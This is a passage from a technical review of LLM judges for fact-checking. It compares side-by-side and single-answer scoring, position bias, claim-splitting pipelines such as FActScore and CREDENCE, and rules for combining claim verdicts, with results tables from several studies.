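| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Guessing would score 50% on the adversarial pairs, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36% means it usually preferred the attractive wrong answer. The effect was much smaller in the strongest judge, GPT-4o, whose drop amounts to about six pairs.

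Jeong and colleagues asked AI judges to give the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing one, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose. Because the prompt asked for weaknesses in both answers, naming a flaw does not show that the judge recognised it as decisive.

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged two answers to a request for an example of artificial intelligence. The first listed many applications, and the second described a robot vacuum cleaner. When the model compared the answers directly, it preferred the list for its breadth. When it first assessed each answer separately, it noted that the list didn't meet the request for one example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner answer.

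Having the judge assess each answer without seeing the other before making a final choice raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68% to 78%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 36% to 54%. Asking for the same two assessments with both answers in view raised accuracy only to 69% and 38%. As with answer-first checking, the benefit came from hiding the other text. On ordinary pairs, separate assessments lowered accuracy by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 and made almost no difference for the other two models.

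Tripathi and colleagues found a similar weakness by changing style alone. They took the answer a judge had rejected and had a model make it sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judges' preference flipped in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score would also look stable on this test. But when the worse answer broke its instructions and sounded assertive, separate scores still identified the better one, while side-by-side accuracy dropped sharply.

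*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which text written to attack the judge swayed it more easily when it scored one answer than when it compared two.

### When single scores cannot separate the answers

An audit from March 2026 appears to favour comparing answers instead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

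The audit uses recovery to measure how much these ties harm the judge's choices. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. If random choice gives an average quality of 0.80 and perfect choice gives 0.90, a judge whose choices average 0.82 has a recovery of 20%. With single scores, GPT-5's recovery was 21%.

Landesberg then tested both formats on 7,000 pairs:

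| | Single scores | Side-by-side |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference where neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that had tied when GPT-5 scored each answer separately. In 3,662 of these pairs, one answer was better according to the reference. When GPT-5 compared the answers side by side, it picked a winner in 98% of those 3,662 pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart, even though it had given them equal scores.

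Finer scores alone may not close the gap. In a separate test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, but raised accuracy only from 48% to 51%.

The 61% is probably higher than a pipeline would achieve with similar answers, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. In a stricter test, the judge compared all six pairs among four answers, and this worked less well than scoring each answer separately. GPT-5's recovery was 80% with single scores and 69% with comparisons, and GPT-4.1-mini's was 26% and 12%. These tests had only 40 and 100 prompts, but they show that the gain from comparing pairs does not necessarily carry over to choosing among four answers.

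### Why both findings can hold

The two studies used different kinds of pairs. In adversarial pairs, the most visible difference favors the wrong answer, so judges drawn to visible differences are misled. In ordinary pairs, the fuller or clearer answer is often the better one, so the same tendency helps. Jeong and colleagues' results on ordinary pairs agree with Landesberg's main finding.

For the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues also calculated single scores differently, averaging the possible scores from 1 to 5 weighted by the probability the model gave each. These fractional scores rarely tie, whereas ties were GPT-5's biggest weakness in Landesberg's audit. Ties do not explain the whole difference between scoring and comparing, though. On a further set of 358 mostly ordinary pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the human label 90% of the time with weighted scores and 94% when it compared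 the answers side by side.

The ordinary pairs in both studies have labels for overall quality rather than truth. A judge that prefers confident, well-organised answers may match those labels partly because people like such answers too. The adversarial pairs are closer to fact-checking in one respect, because an attractive answer can still fail the stated requirement.

### Position bias

Side-by-side judging adds position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks the first position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

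*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on choosing between summaries. GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position after the summaries were swapped in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. The favoured position also varies by judge. *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, found that when Claude Haiku 4.5 stuck to one position, it chose the second in nearly all pairs, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

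Stronger models tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for each of 21 judges. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss unstable verdicts, because a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero.

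Some reversals are random. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges changed about 3% of their verdicts when they received the same input again. Swapping the order of the answers did not change which of two models won overall, but one of those models was clearly stronger. Position probably matters more when the answers are close in quality.

A verdict that reverses when the two answers are swapped doesn't reliably indicate which answer is right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better answer. Their first verdicts were right 47 to 51% of the time on pairs where swapping reversed the choice, and 60 to 69% of the time where it did not. Swapping therefore identifies many unreliable verdicts, but at least 31% of the stable ones were still wrong. It also doesn't correct for a judge's preference for polished writing, because a wrong answer is equally polished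 in either position.

### Pairs that differ in faithfulness to a source

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents ContextualJudgeBench, which is closer to claim checking because the judge also receives a source text. The benchmark has 2,000 pairs, including 500 in which one answer or summary is more faithful to the source. In one pair, both answers correctly say that the Minnesota Timberwolves had the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft, but one adds a claim about the 2018 draft that the source does not support.

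A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so random choice scores 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3% across the whole benchmark. The table shows the results for faithfulness.

| Judge | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% |
| MiniCheck-7B (scores each answer separately) | 83.2% | 70.4% |

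MiniCheck is a small model trained to detect statements that a source does not support. It nearly matched o1 on answers to questions and beat it by 11 points on summaries. The scoring favours MiniCheck because it scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers does not affect its scores and even random scores would get 50%. The result shows that a specialised single-answer checker can compete with much larger side-by-side judges, but it does not isolate the effect of the format, because MiniCheck was also trained differently.

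The judges did worse when the source did not contain the answer. In these pairs, one response correctly declined to answer and the other invented something. o1 chose the refusal in both presentation orders only 48.4% of the time, and Skywork-70B, a model trained specifically as a judge, did so 11.2% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges are biased towards responses with more substance. A fact-checking pipeline that compares responses can therefore favor a made-up claim over a correct statement that the source doesn't contain the answer.

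### What each format can support about truth

A side-by-side verdict supports the conclusion that one answer is more likely to be right than the other. It is evidence that the winner is true only if there is separate reason to think at least one of the two is right. Comparing the answers also doesn't help a judge find an error they share, such as the same wrong attendance total, because they don't differ on that point.

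When a judge checks each answer separately against a source, it can accept both or reject both, and researchers can measure its misses and false alarms directly. If the judge gives scores instead, researchers need a tested cut-off to turn them into verdicts before measuring those errors. An answer that scores 85 out of 100 may still contain a false claim.

A pipeline that has several drafts can use both formats, choosing a draft by comparison and then checking its claims one by one against the source. The second step can catch errors in the chosen draft, but if a correct draft lost to a more polished one, the pipeline can recover it only by keeping the losing drafts and returning to them when the chosen one fails.

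## When does splitting a text into separate claims help, and when does it hurt?

When a judge checks a draft claim by claim, a model usually splits the draft into claims first. If that model drops or distorts a claim, even a perfect judge cannot correct the error.

An example from *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small checking model of the same name, shows why splitting might help. A sentence from a summary of a news interview says that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse for weather and rejected it for labour problems. The sentence makes four claims, and only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong. A judge that reads the whole sentence may accept it because most of it matches the interview, whereas checking each claim separately requires a verdict on the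 wrong one.

### How a decomposed pipeline works

FActScore, a 2023 method that later ones built on, uses a model to split a generated biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. A checker compares each fact with Wikipedia, and the biography's score is the share of facts the checker finds supported. A biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 facts. SAFE, from 2024, takes its evidence from Google searches. VeriScore, the slow system that VeriFastScore was built to replace, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

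Pipelines that split a text into separate claims extract the claims, restore any context the claims have lost, find evidence, check each claim, and combine the verdicts. Each step can add errors.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a checker was right about a whole text but wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of splitting error:

- **Omission.** The splitter leaves out a claim, a detail, or a link such as cause or contrast.
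- **Ambiguity.** A claim contains "he", "this event" or half a name, and nobody can tell what it refers to.
- **Over-splitting.** The splitter repeats itself or breaks simple facts into fragments.
- **Alteration.** A claim no longer means what the text meant.

One text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, ended by listing what the aircraft's success would depend on. FActScore's prompt produced the claim that "one factor is its performance in combat situations", omitting what the factor affected. VeriScore's prompt left out the closing sentence entirely. In a larger sample, where GPT-4o labelled the errors, over-splitting was again more common with FActScore, and omissions with VeriScore. Omissions are more dangerous for a pipeline meant to catch mistakes, because the judge cannot flag a claim it never receives.

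Splitting a text can change its claims in small ways. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) found that splitting with FActScore's prompt dropped the number from "1,000 years" in one claim about the climate. In another, it turned a report of what people said they thought into a statement of what they believed.

A sentence also has no fixed number of claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT extracted more than the annotators from 48 of those sentences and fewer from 18.

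The second step makes each claim readable on its own. Tran and colleagues split a sentence about Albert Einstein into two claims, and the second began "He received the Nobel Prize". Replacing "He" with his name makes the claim clear. Other context is harder to restore. If a text says that a database crash at 09:18 caused a website outage, their prompt instructs the model to write one claim about the crash and one about the outage. The outage claim no longer includes the time, and neither claim says that the crash caused the outage, so checking them would not catch a false causal link.

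Claimify, a method from 2025, selects what to check, resolves ambiguities and then extracts claims in separate steps, according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own splitter works in a similar order but also identifies relations such as cause, time and comparison, so that the claims can preserve them. If the surrounding sentences don't make clear what a sentence refers to, the splitter has to report this instead of guessing.

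Errors from the first two steps carry over into the search for evidence. A search for the unnamed "factor" above could return unrelated pages. If the evidence is irrelevant, the judge will probably flag a correct claim as unsupported. If the evidence is about a different person with the same name, the judge may accept a false claim.

### The cost of requiring every claim to pass

The last step combines the verdicts on individual claims into one verdict on the whole text. The simplest rule passes the text only if every claim passes, since a text with one false claim is not fully correct. But under this rule a single false alarm fails a correct text, and each additional claim gives the judge another chance to raise one.

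Let a be the probability that the judge wrongly flags a correct claim. It accepts one correct claim with probability 1 − a, and it accepts all n claims of a fully correct text with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. So the strict rule rejects a fully correct text with probability

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.05, that is 40% for 10 claims, 64% for 20, and 74 to 88% for the 26 to 41 facts in a FActScore biography.

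The formula assumes that a is the same for every claim and that the judge's errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance when the judge misreads a passage that several claims depend on, and clustering lowers the rate at which the strict rule rejects correct texts. If the false alarms in a text always occurred together, that rate would be only 5%, however long the text.

Splitting may also lower a, the chance that a judge wrongly rejects a correct claim, because short claims are easier to check. But a has to fall a long way to reduce false alarms on whole texts. If a judge wrongly rejects 20% of correct texts when it reads them whole, splitting each text into 10 claims reduces false alarms only if a is below 2.2%.

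More lenient rules produce fewer of these false alarms but more misses. The table is for a text of 10 claims and a judge that flags 5% of correct claims and 70% of wrong ones, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule for accepting the text | Rejects a fully correct text | Accepts a text with one wrong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must pass | 40% | 19% |
| At least 90% of claims must pass | 9% | 72% |
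| More than half must pass | Almost never | Almost always |

A majority vote makes sense when several judges check the same claim, but not when one judge checks several different claims. In the second case, the vote shows only whether the text is mostly right, and nine true claims are no evidence that the tenth is true.

The strict rule scores best in the last column partly by accident. It rejects 81% of the texts with one wrong claim, but 11 of those 81 percentage points come from texts where the judge missed the wrong claim and flagged a correct one instead. The judge's d' is 2.17 for single claims but only 1.13 for these texts, because each text gives it one chance to catch a wrong claim and nine chances to raise a false alarm.

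FActScore reports the share of supported claims instead of setting a pass mark. That share depends on the splitter as well as on the text. The basketball answer has one wrong claim out of three, so it scores 67%. If the splitter also listed the claims that the WNBA is a league and that 2024 is a year, the same answer would score 80%. Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt produced many overlapping or trivial claims, such as the claim that a date is a date.

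Hu and colleagues combined the verdicts with a harmonic mean. Their checkers gave each claim a score from 0 to 1, and a text passed if

n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + ... + 1/sₙ) > 0.5

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. They preferred this to taking the lowest score, which lets a single mistake by the checker sink a text. Low scores still count heavily. Nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.86 but a harmonic mean of 0.34, so the text fails. However, the rule becomes more lenient as texts grow. With 29 claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.59 and the text passes.

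It is also sensitive to how extreme the checker's scores are. If the low score in that 30-claim text were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the text would fail even with the other 29 claims at 0.99. This may explain why ClearCheck, a checker that tends to give very confident scores, flagged far too many long answers in Magomere and colleagues' study after their splitter had divided each one into more than 30 claims.

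### Short claims and strong judges gain little

*MiniCheck* tested splitting under the strict rule on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark of claims paired with documents. Most of the benchmark's claims contain two to four atomic facts. The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on whole claims and 75.6% on split ones. The scores of seven specialised checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Splitting raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the test set from $107 to $212.

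Rewriting claims so that they made sense alone did not help either. The researchers used GPT-4 for this step, and it changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's accuracy as a judge stayed the same, and no specialised checker improved. The benchmark already supplies each claim's document, so the judge could usually guess what a pronoun meant. The researchers still expect both splitting and rewriting to matter when a pipeline has to search for its own evidence.

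Hu and colleagues did include that search. They compared checking whole texts with splitting them in three ways, using the prompts from VeriScore, FActScore and WiCE (a dataset of claims from Wikipedia). The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Texts and checker | Whole | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
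| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

They conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and tends to harm strong ones. The results on Wikipedia claims fit this: AlignScore, which was barely better than guessing, improved slightly with two of the prompts, while MiniCheck lost accuracy with all three. The results on ChatGPT answers fit less well, because GPT-4o-mini was the stronger checker and still gained two points from VeriScore's prompt. A clearer pattern is that FActScore's prompt, which split the text most finely, did worst in every row except AlignScore's.

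Splitting also raised MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers from 0.48 to about 0.68. Its balanced accuracy rose by at most two points, so most of that apparent improvement probably reflects a change in how strongly MiniCheck favors one verdict over the other.

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Without splitting, one search can fail with probability e, so the pipeline's accuracy is roughly

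A(whole text) × (1 − e)

With splitting, the checker has easier material, but the pipeline also has splitting errors, D, and the accumulated errors of many searches, R:

A(single claim) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

In an invented example where e and D are both 5% and R is 15%, a weak checker's accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on single claims, and splitting raises the pipeline's accuracy from 57% to 65%. With a strong checker that improves from 85% to 90%, splitting lowers the pipeline's accuracy from 81% to 73%. Hu and colleagues did not measure D and R separately. The formula also counts every search or splitting error as a wrong verdict, although a pipeline can still reach the right answer after such an error.

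### How finely to split

The trade-off implies that the best number of claims grows with the length of the text. Hu and colleagues tested this by joining one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat's answers and telling GPT-4o to split each combination into a specified number of parts.

| Sentences in the text | F1 when whole | Best F1 | Parts at the best F1 | F1 with nine parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
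| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 or 4 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.62 |

Any splitting lowered the score for single sentences. Splitting raised the score by 0.11 for five-sentence texts, but for both five and nine sentences, the best result came from using fewer parts than sentences. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because a longer text is more likely to contain a false claim, which changes what F1 measures. Within each row, the texts and labels stay the same, so these comparisons are the most direct evidence that splitting can help but can also be excessive.

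Two other tests in the study provide weaker evidence. When the researchers lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences, splitting no longer hurt MiniCheck. But they kept the original labels even though an added sentence might be unsupported, and balanced accuracy was only 56 to 57% with any kind of splitting. When they shortened the ChatGPT answers, the small gains from splitting became small losses.

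Repairing bad splits helped more. When a model reviewed FActScore's claims for the four kinds of error and rewrote them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. That is close to its score with VeriScore's prompt, so bad splits, rather than splitting itself, caused much of the harm.

### Letting the checker choose

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) tried to learn how finely to split text for each checker. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0 and a claim with four has atomicity 2. Different checkers were most confident at different levels of atomicity. One small Llama model that searched for evidence was most confident on claims with two facts, whereas FActScore is designed to split text into claims with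 one fact each.

Their method, dynamic decomposition, trains a small network to decide whether to split a claim in two. It then makes the same decision about each new piece until it decides to stop. The reward is the change in the checker's confidence:

confidence = |p(True) − p(False)|

Compared with fixed prompts, this raised confidence by an average of 0.07 and accuracy by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on confidence means that each new piece doesn't need a correct label, and confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across the settings tested. But this training rewards a confident checker equally whether it is right or wrong.

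Magomere and colleagues later tested the method on a wider range of texts. On Bing Chat's long answers, it accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. It split these answers, which were about 350 tokens long, into an average of only 1.7 claims. Lu and colleagues had developed the method on claims from short biographies, and the original tests covered claims containing one to four facts.

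| Splitter | Average claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues' splitter | 8.1 | 71.4% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |

Moderate splitting again does better in these averages over six test settings, but the averages don't isolate its effect, because the researchers ran dynamic decomposition with its original models, including a different checker.

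Magomere and colleagues' splitter was much more balanced on the Bing Chat answers, accepting 61% of the supported ones and catching 50% of the unsupported ones. Most of that difference reflects a weaker bias toward one verdict. Calculated from the published rates, bias (c) falls from 1.47 to 0.14, while sensitivity (d') rises only from 0.13 to 0.28. Neither pipeline could reliably distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

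One splitter was trained with rewards for correct format, accurate verdicts from the checker, and claims that met a quality checklist. A version trained without the checklist or any worked examples produced fewer, coarser claims. It improved on biographies, which it had trained on, but did worse on ChatGPT answers than the same model with no training. Training a splitter to suit a checker on one kind of text can therefore make it worse at splitting another.

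### Evidence for each part

A pipeline can also split a text well but then give the judge the wrong evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. FActScore's method split the claims into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the news article sentences relevant to each part. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then judged whether the original claims were true or false.

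The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

| What the judge received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| The same, plus correct verdicts on the parts | 0.587 |
| Parts with their own evidence | 0.549 |
| The same, plus correct verdicts on the parts | 0.627 |

The gain of 0.06 in the last row is the study's main evidence for splitting. The judge achieved it only when given human-selected evidence for each part and the correct verdicts on the parts, which a working pipeline has to determine itself. With the selected evidence alone, the judge did slightly worse than with the whole claim.

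When the judge received verdicts on the parts from another model, Qwen3, instead of the correct ones, its performance depended heavily on how the evidence was arranged. Macro F1 was 0.596 when each part had its own evidence and 0.434 when all the evidence was repeated. The lower score is clearly worse than the score without splitting, but the higher one is not clearly better, because these tests used a smaller set of claims and that score varied considerably between runs.

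The researchers also tried splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts on two existing datasets. On MMM-Fact, which has several sources for each claim, macro F1 fell by 0.07. On COVID-Fact, it fell by 0.01, which could be due to chance. The loss of 0.07 and the gain of 0.06 come from different datasets and set-ups, so the gap between them does not measure the value of matching evidence to claims.

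### Claims that keep their details

Tran and colleagues' splitter must preserve names, numbers and reporting verbs such as "said" or "warned". They compared it with FActScore's prompt on five fact-checking datasets. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did the splitting, and a version trained for fact-checking was the judge. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Dataset | Whole claim | FActScore's prompt | CREDENCE |
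|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
| PubHealth (public health) | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 49.4% | 71.2% |

Most FEVER claims are already single facts, so splitting them could help little and could do harm. The scientific claims often combined several findings. One stated that a gene variant raised the levels of two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease and so caused certain neurons to degenerate. The evidence supported the parts about protein levels but contradicted the part about neurons. The judge accepted the whole claim, but rejected the part about neurons when it stood alone.

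The size of the gain on SciFact is harder to interpret. About two-thirds of the claims were false, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 66%, well above the 54% it scored on whole claims. Any procedure that made the judge more likely to reject claims would have raised its score. A strict rule for combining verdicts does this, but the paper describes its rule as strict in one place and as a majority vote in another.

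A separate result for FActScore's prompt supports this concern. Across four datasets, splitting raised average accuracy by about 14 points but lowered the area under the curve (AUC) in all four. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random true claim above a random false one, so it measures how well the judge ranks claims, regardless of the threshold.

### Claims about numbers

A judge can get a numerical claim wrong even when there is little to split. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure, and another gave 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The judge treated the two amounts as different and returned "Conflicting" instead of "True".

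The researchers call this reasoning drift, meaning that the judge is heading towards a correct verdict but abandons it after misreading varied evidence. They found it in about 34% of claims in QuanTemp, a dataset of real numerical claims. Drift was worse for claims with several aspects, which may be a reason to split them. But splitting would not help with the Kenyan claim, which already concerns a single amount, because the judge would still have to convert dollars into shillings.

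Their remedy was to have the judge reason through a claim several times and let a second trained model choose the most plausible line of reasoning. This improved results on QuanTemp by 18.8% over a single attempt. To save computation, they gave the judge only one attempt at claims it could probably settle whole, and several at claims similar to those it had previously failed to settle without breaking them into sub-questions.

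## Which errors does claim-by-claim checking fail to see?

Claim-by-claim checking tests only the statements a text makes, even when the splitter and judge are perfect. A text can pass every check and still mislead, either because it leaves something out or because its true statements together imply something false.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gives an example of the first problem. The question is when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. In the reference, construction started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch did not begin until 26 October 1928. An answer that gives only the 1923 date makes one claim, which is true, and nothing in the answer prompts the judge to look for the 1928 date.

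Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example of the second problem in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In simplified form, the source says that Mike was violent towards Amy, that she left him, and that she later went out with John. A summary says that Amy went out with John, that Mike became violent, and that she then left him. All three events happened, but the summary suggests that Mike became violent because Amy went out with John. A splitter turns the summary into three claims that each match the source, so checking them separately misses the false order.

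### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

A judge can detect an omission only by comparing the answer with what it should contain. Zhang therefore compared four single-call ways of prompting a judge. The judge received a question, a reference and an answer, and labeled the answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. Correct but incomplete answers counted as partially supported.

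In the first design, the judge split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. In the second, it followed a holistic rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting either text. In the third, it split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered each one, and in the fourth, it split both the answer and the reference.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and gave each question two answers. One answer copied the reference exactly, so the right verdict was "supported". For TruthfulQA, the other answer was unsupported and usually a common misconception. For ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need several answers, the other answer contained only the first half of those answers. For QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers, it was the first half of the list.

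The table shows the share of correct verdicts. The last column gives the average number of tokens per call (prompt plus reply) for the first three judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran only two of the designs.

| Dataset and design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, split the answer | 97.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 305 |
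| TruthfulQA, holistic rubric | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 322 |
| TruthfulQA, split the reference | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% | – | 303 |
| TruthfulQA, split both | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.8% | – | 402 |
| ASQA, split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 71.5% | 517 |
| ASQA, holistic rubric | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 81.0% | 442 |
| ASQA, split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | – | 568 |
| ASQA, split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | – | 764 |
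| QAMPARI, split the answer | 97.5% | 92.8% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 693 |
| QAMPARI, holistic rubric | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 451 |
| QAMPARI, split the reference | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% | – | 751 |
| QAMPARI, split both | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.3% | – | 1,045 |

On ASQA, a judge that called every answer supported would score 50%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini scored little higher when they split the answer, because they recognised only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers as incomplete. When they split the reference instead, they recognised 87% and 74.5%. They also accepted at least 99% of the complete answers, so they were not just flagging more answers of every kind.

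Splitting the reference used 28 to 29% more tokens than the rubric on ASQA and 63 to 69% more on QAMPARI, where it gained almost nothing because the rubric was already nearly perfect. On ASQA, splitting both texts was less accurate than splitting the reference alone and used about a third more tokens.

On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, by contrast, splitting the answer matched or beat the rubric for every judge, by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, though the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini and Sonnet. One question was about which side of the road people have to drive on. The reference answer was that it depends on the country, and the wrong answer was "the right side". Opus labeled the wrong answer unsupported when it split the answer, but partially supported when it used the rubric. A misconception is a claim in the answer that conflicts with the reference, so a judge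 can catch it by checking the answer's claims.

Besides not splitting the answer, the rubric differed from the main splitting prompt by mentioning completeness. Zhang also tested a splitting prompt that mentioned completeness. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus still scored 78% with that prompt, compared with 88 to 94% with three versions of the rubric.

The format of the reply may matter more. In another test on those 50 answers, the judge used the rubric but had to fill in the claim lists from the splitting design. Opus scored 80% and GPT-4.1 scored 62%. With the ordinary rubric they had scored 88% and 72%, and with splitting they had scored 78% and 58%. Most of the gap between the rubric and splitting therefore appeared without any instruction to split, although the drop in this test was only four or five answers per judge.

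### When an incomplete answer is good enough

Zhang's labels measure how much of the reference an answer covers, but an answer that covers only half of an ASQA reference can still be entirely true. A judge that splits the reference into claims measures almost the same thing as the labels, so its high accuracy there does not mean it is better at judging truth.

The complete answers were also unusually easy to accept because they were copies of the reference, so the near-absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how the judge would treat a complete answer in different words. The prompt for splitting the reference did not tell the judge to check anything the answer added. This design should therefore be weakest on answers that cover the whole reference and then add a false claim, but none of the main tests used such an answer.

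Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all from ASQA. In each case the constructed label was "partially supported", but Zhang considered the answer correct. One of the nine gave the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment to the US constitution, as the question asked, but the reference also covered the amendment's earlier passage by Congress.

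Changing those nine labels reversed the ranking. The table shows the number of correct verdicts out of 60, scored first against the constructed labels and then against Zhang's own.

| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Holistic rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Split the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

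Splitting the answer and using the rubric differ by only one or two verdicts. One person assigned the labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts. The check shows that the ranking depends on whether an omission counts as an error, but it cannot show which design most people would prefer.

A third test used answers written by models. Opus and Sonnet each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled these 100 answers complete and shortened versions of them incomplete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38% of the full answers, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer. GPT-4.1 called 77% of the full answers and 75% of the shortened ones incomplete, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two.

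Both sets of labels in this test are unreliable. Nobody checked whether the full answers covered everything in the reference, so many of the rejections may have been right by a strict standard. The shortening method also left 25 answers unchanged except for an added full stop. Even so, a pipeline that held ordinary answers to this standard would flag most of them.

Zhang concludes that the choice of which text a judge splits should depend on what the label measures. If the label measures whether an answer's claims are true, the judge can split the answer. If it measures whether the answer covers the reference, the judge should split the reference, provided the reference contains what a good answer needs and little else. The rubric takes fewer resources than either kind of splitting, so it is worth trying first.

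### Finding lines that someone has removed

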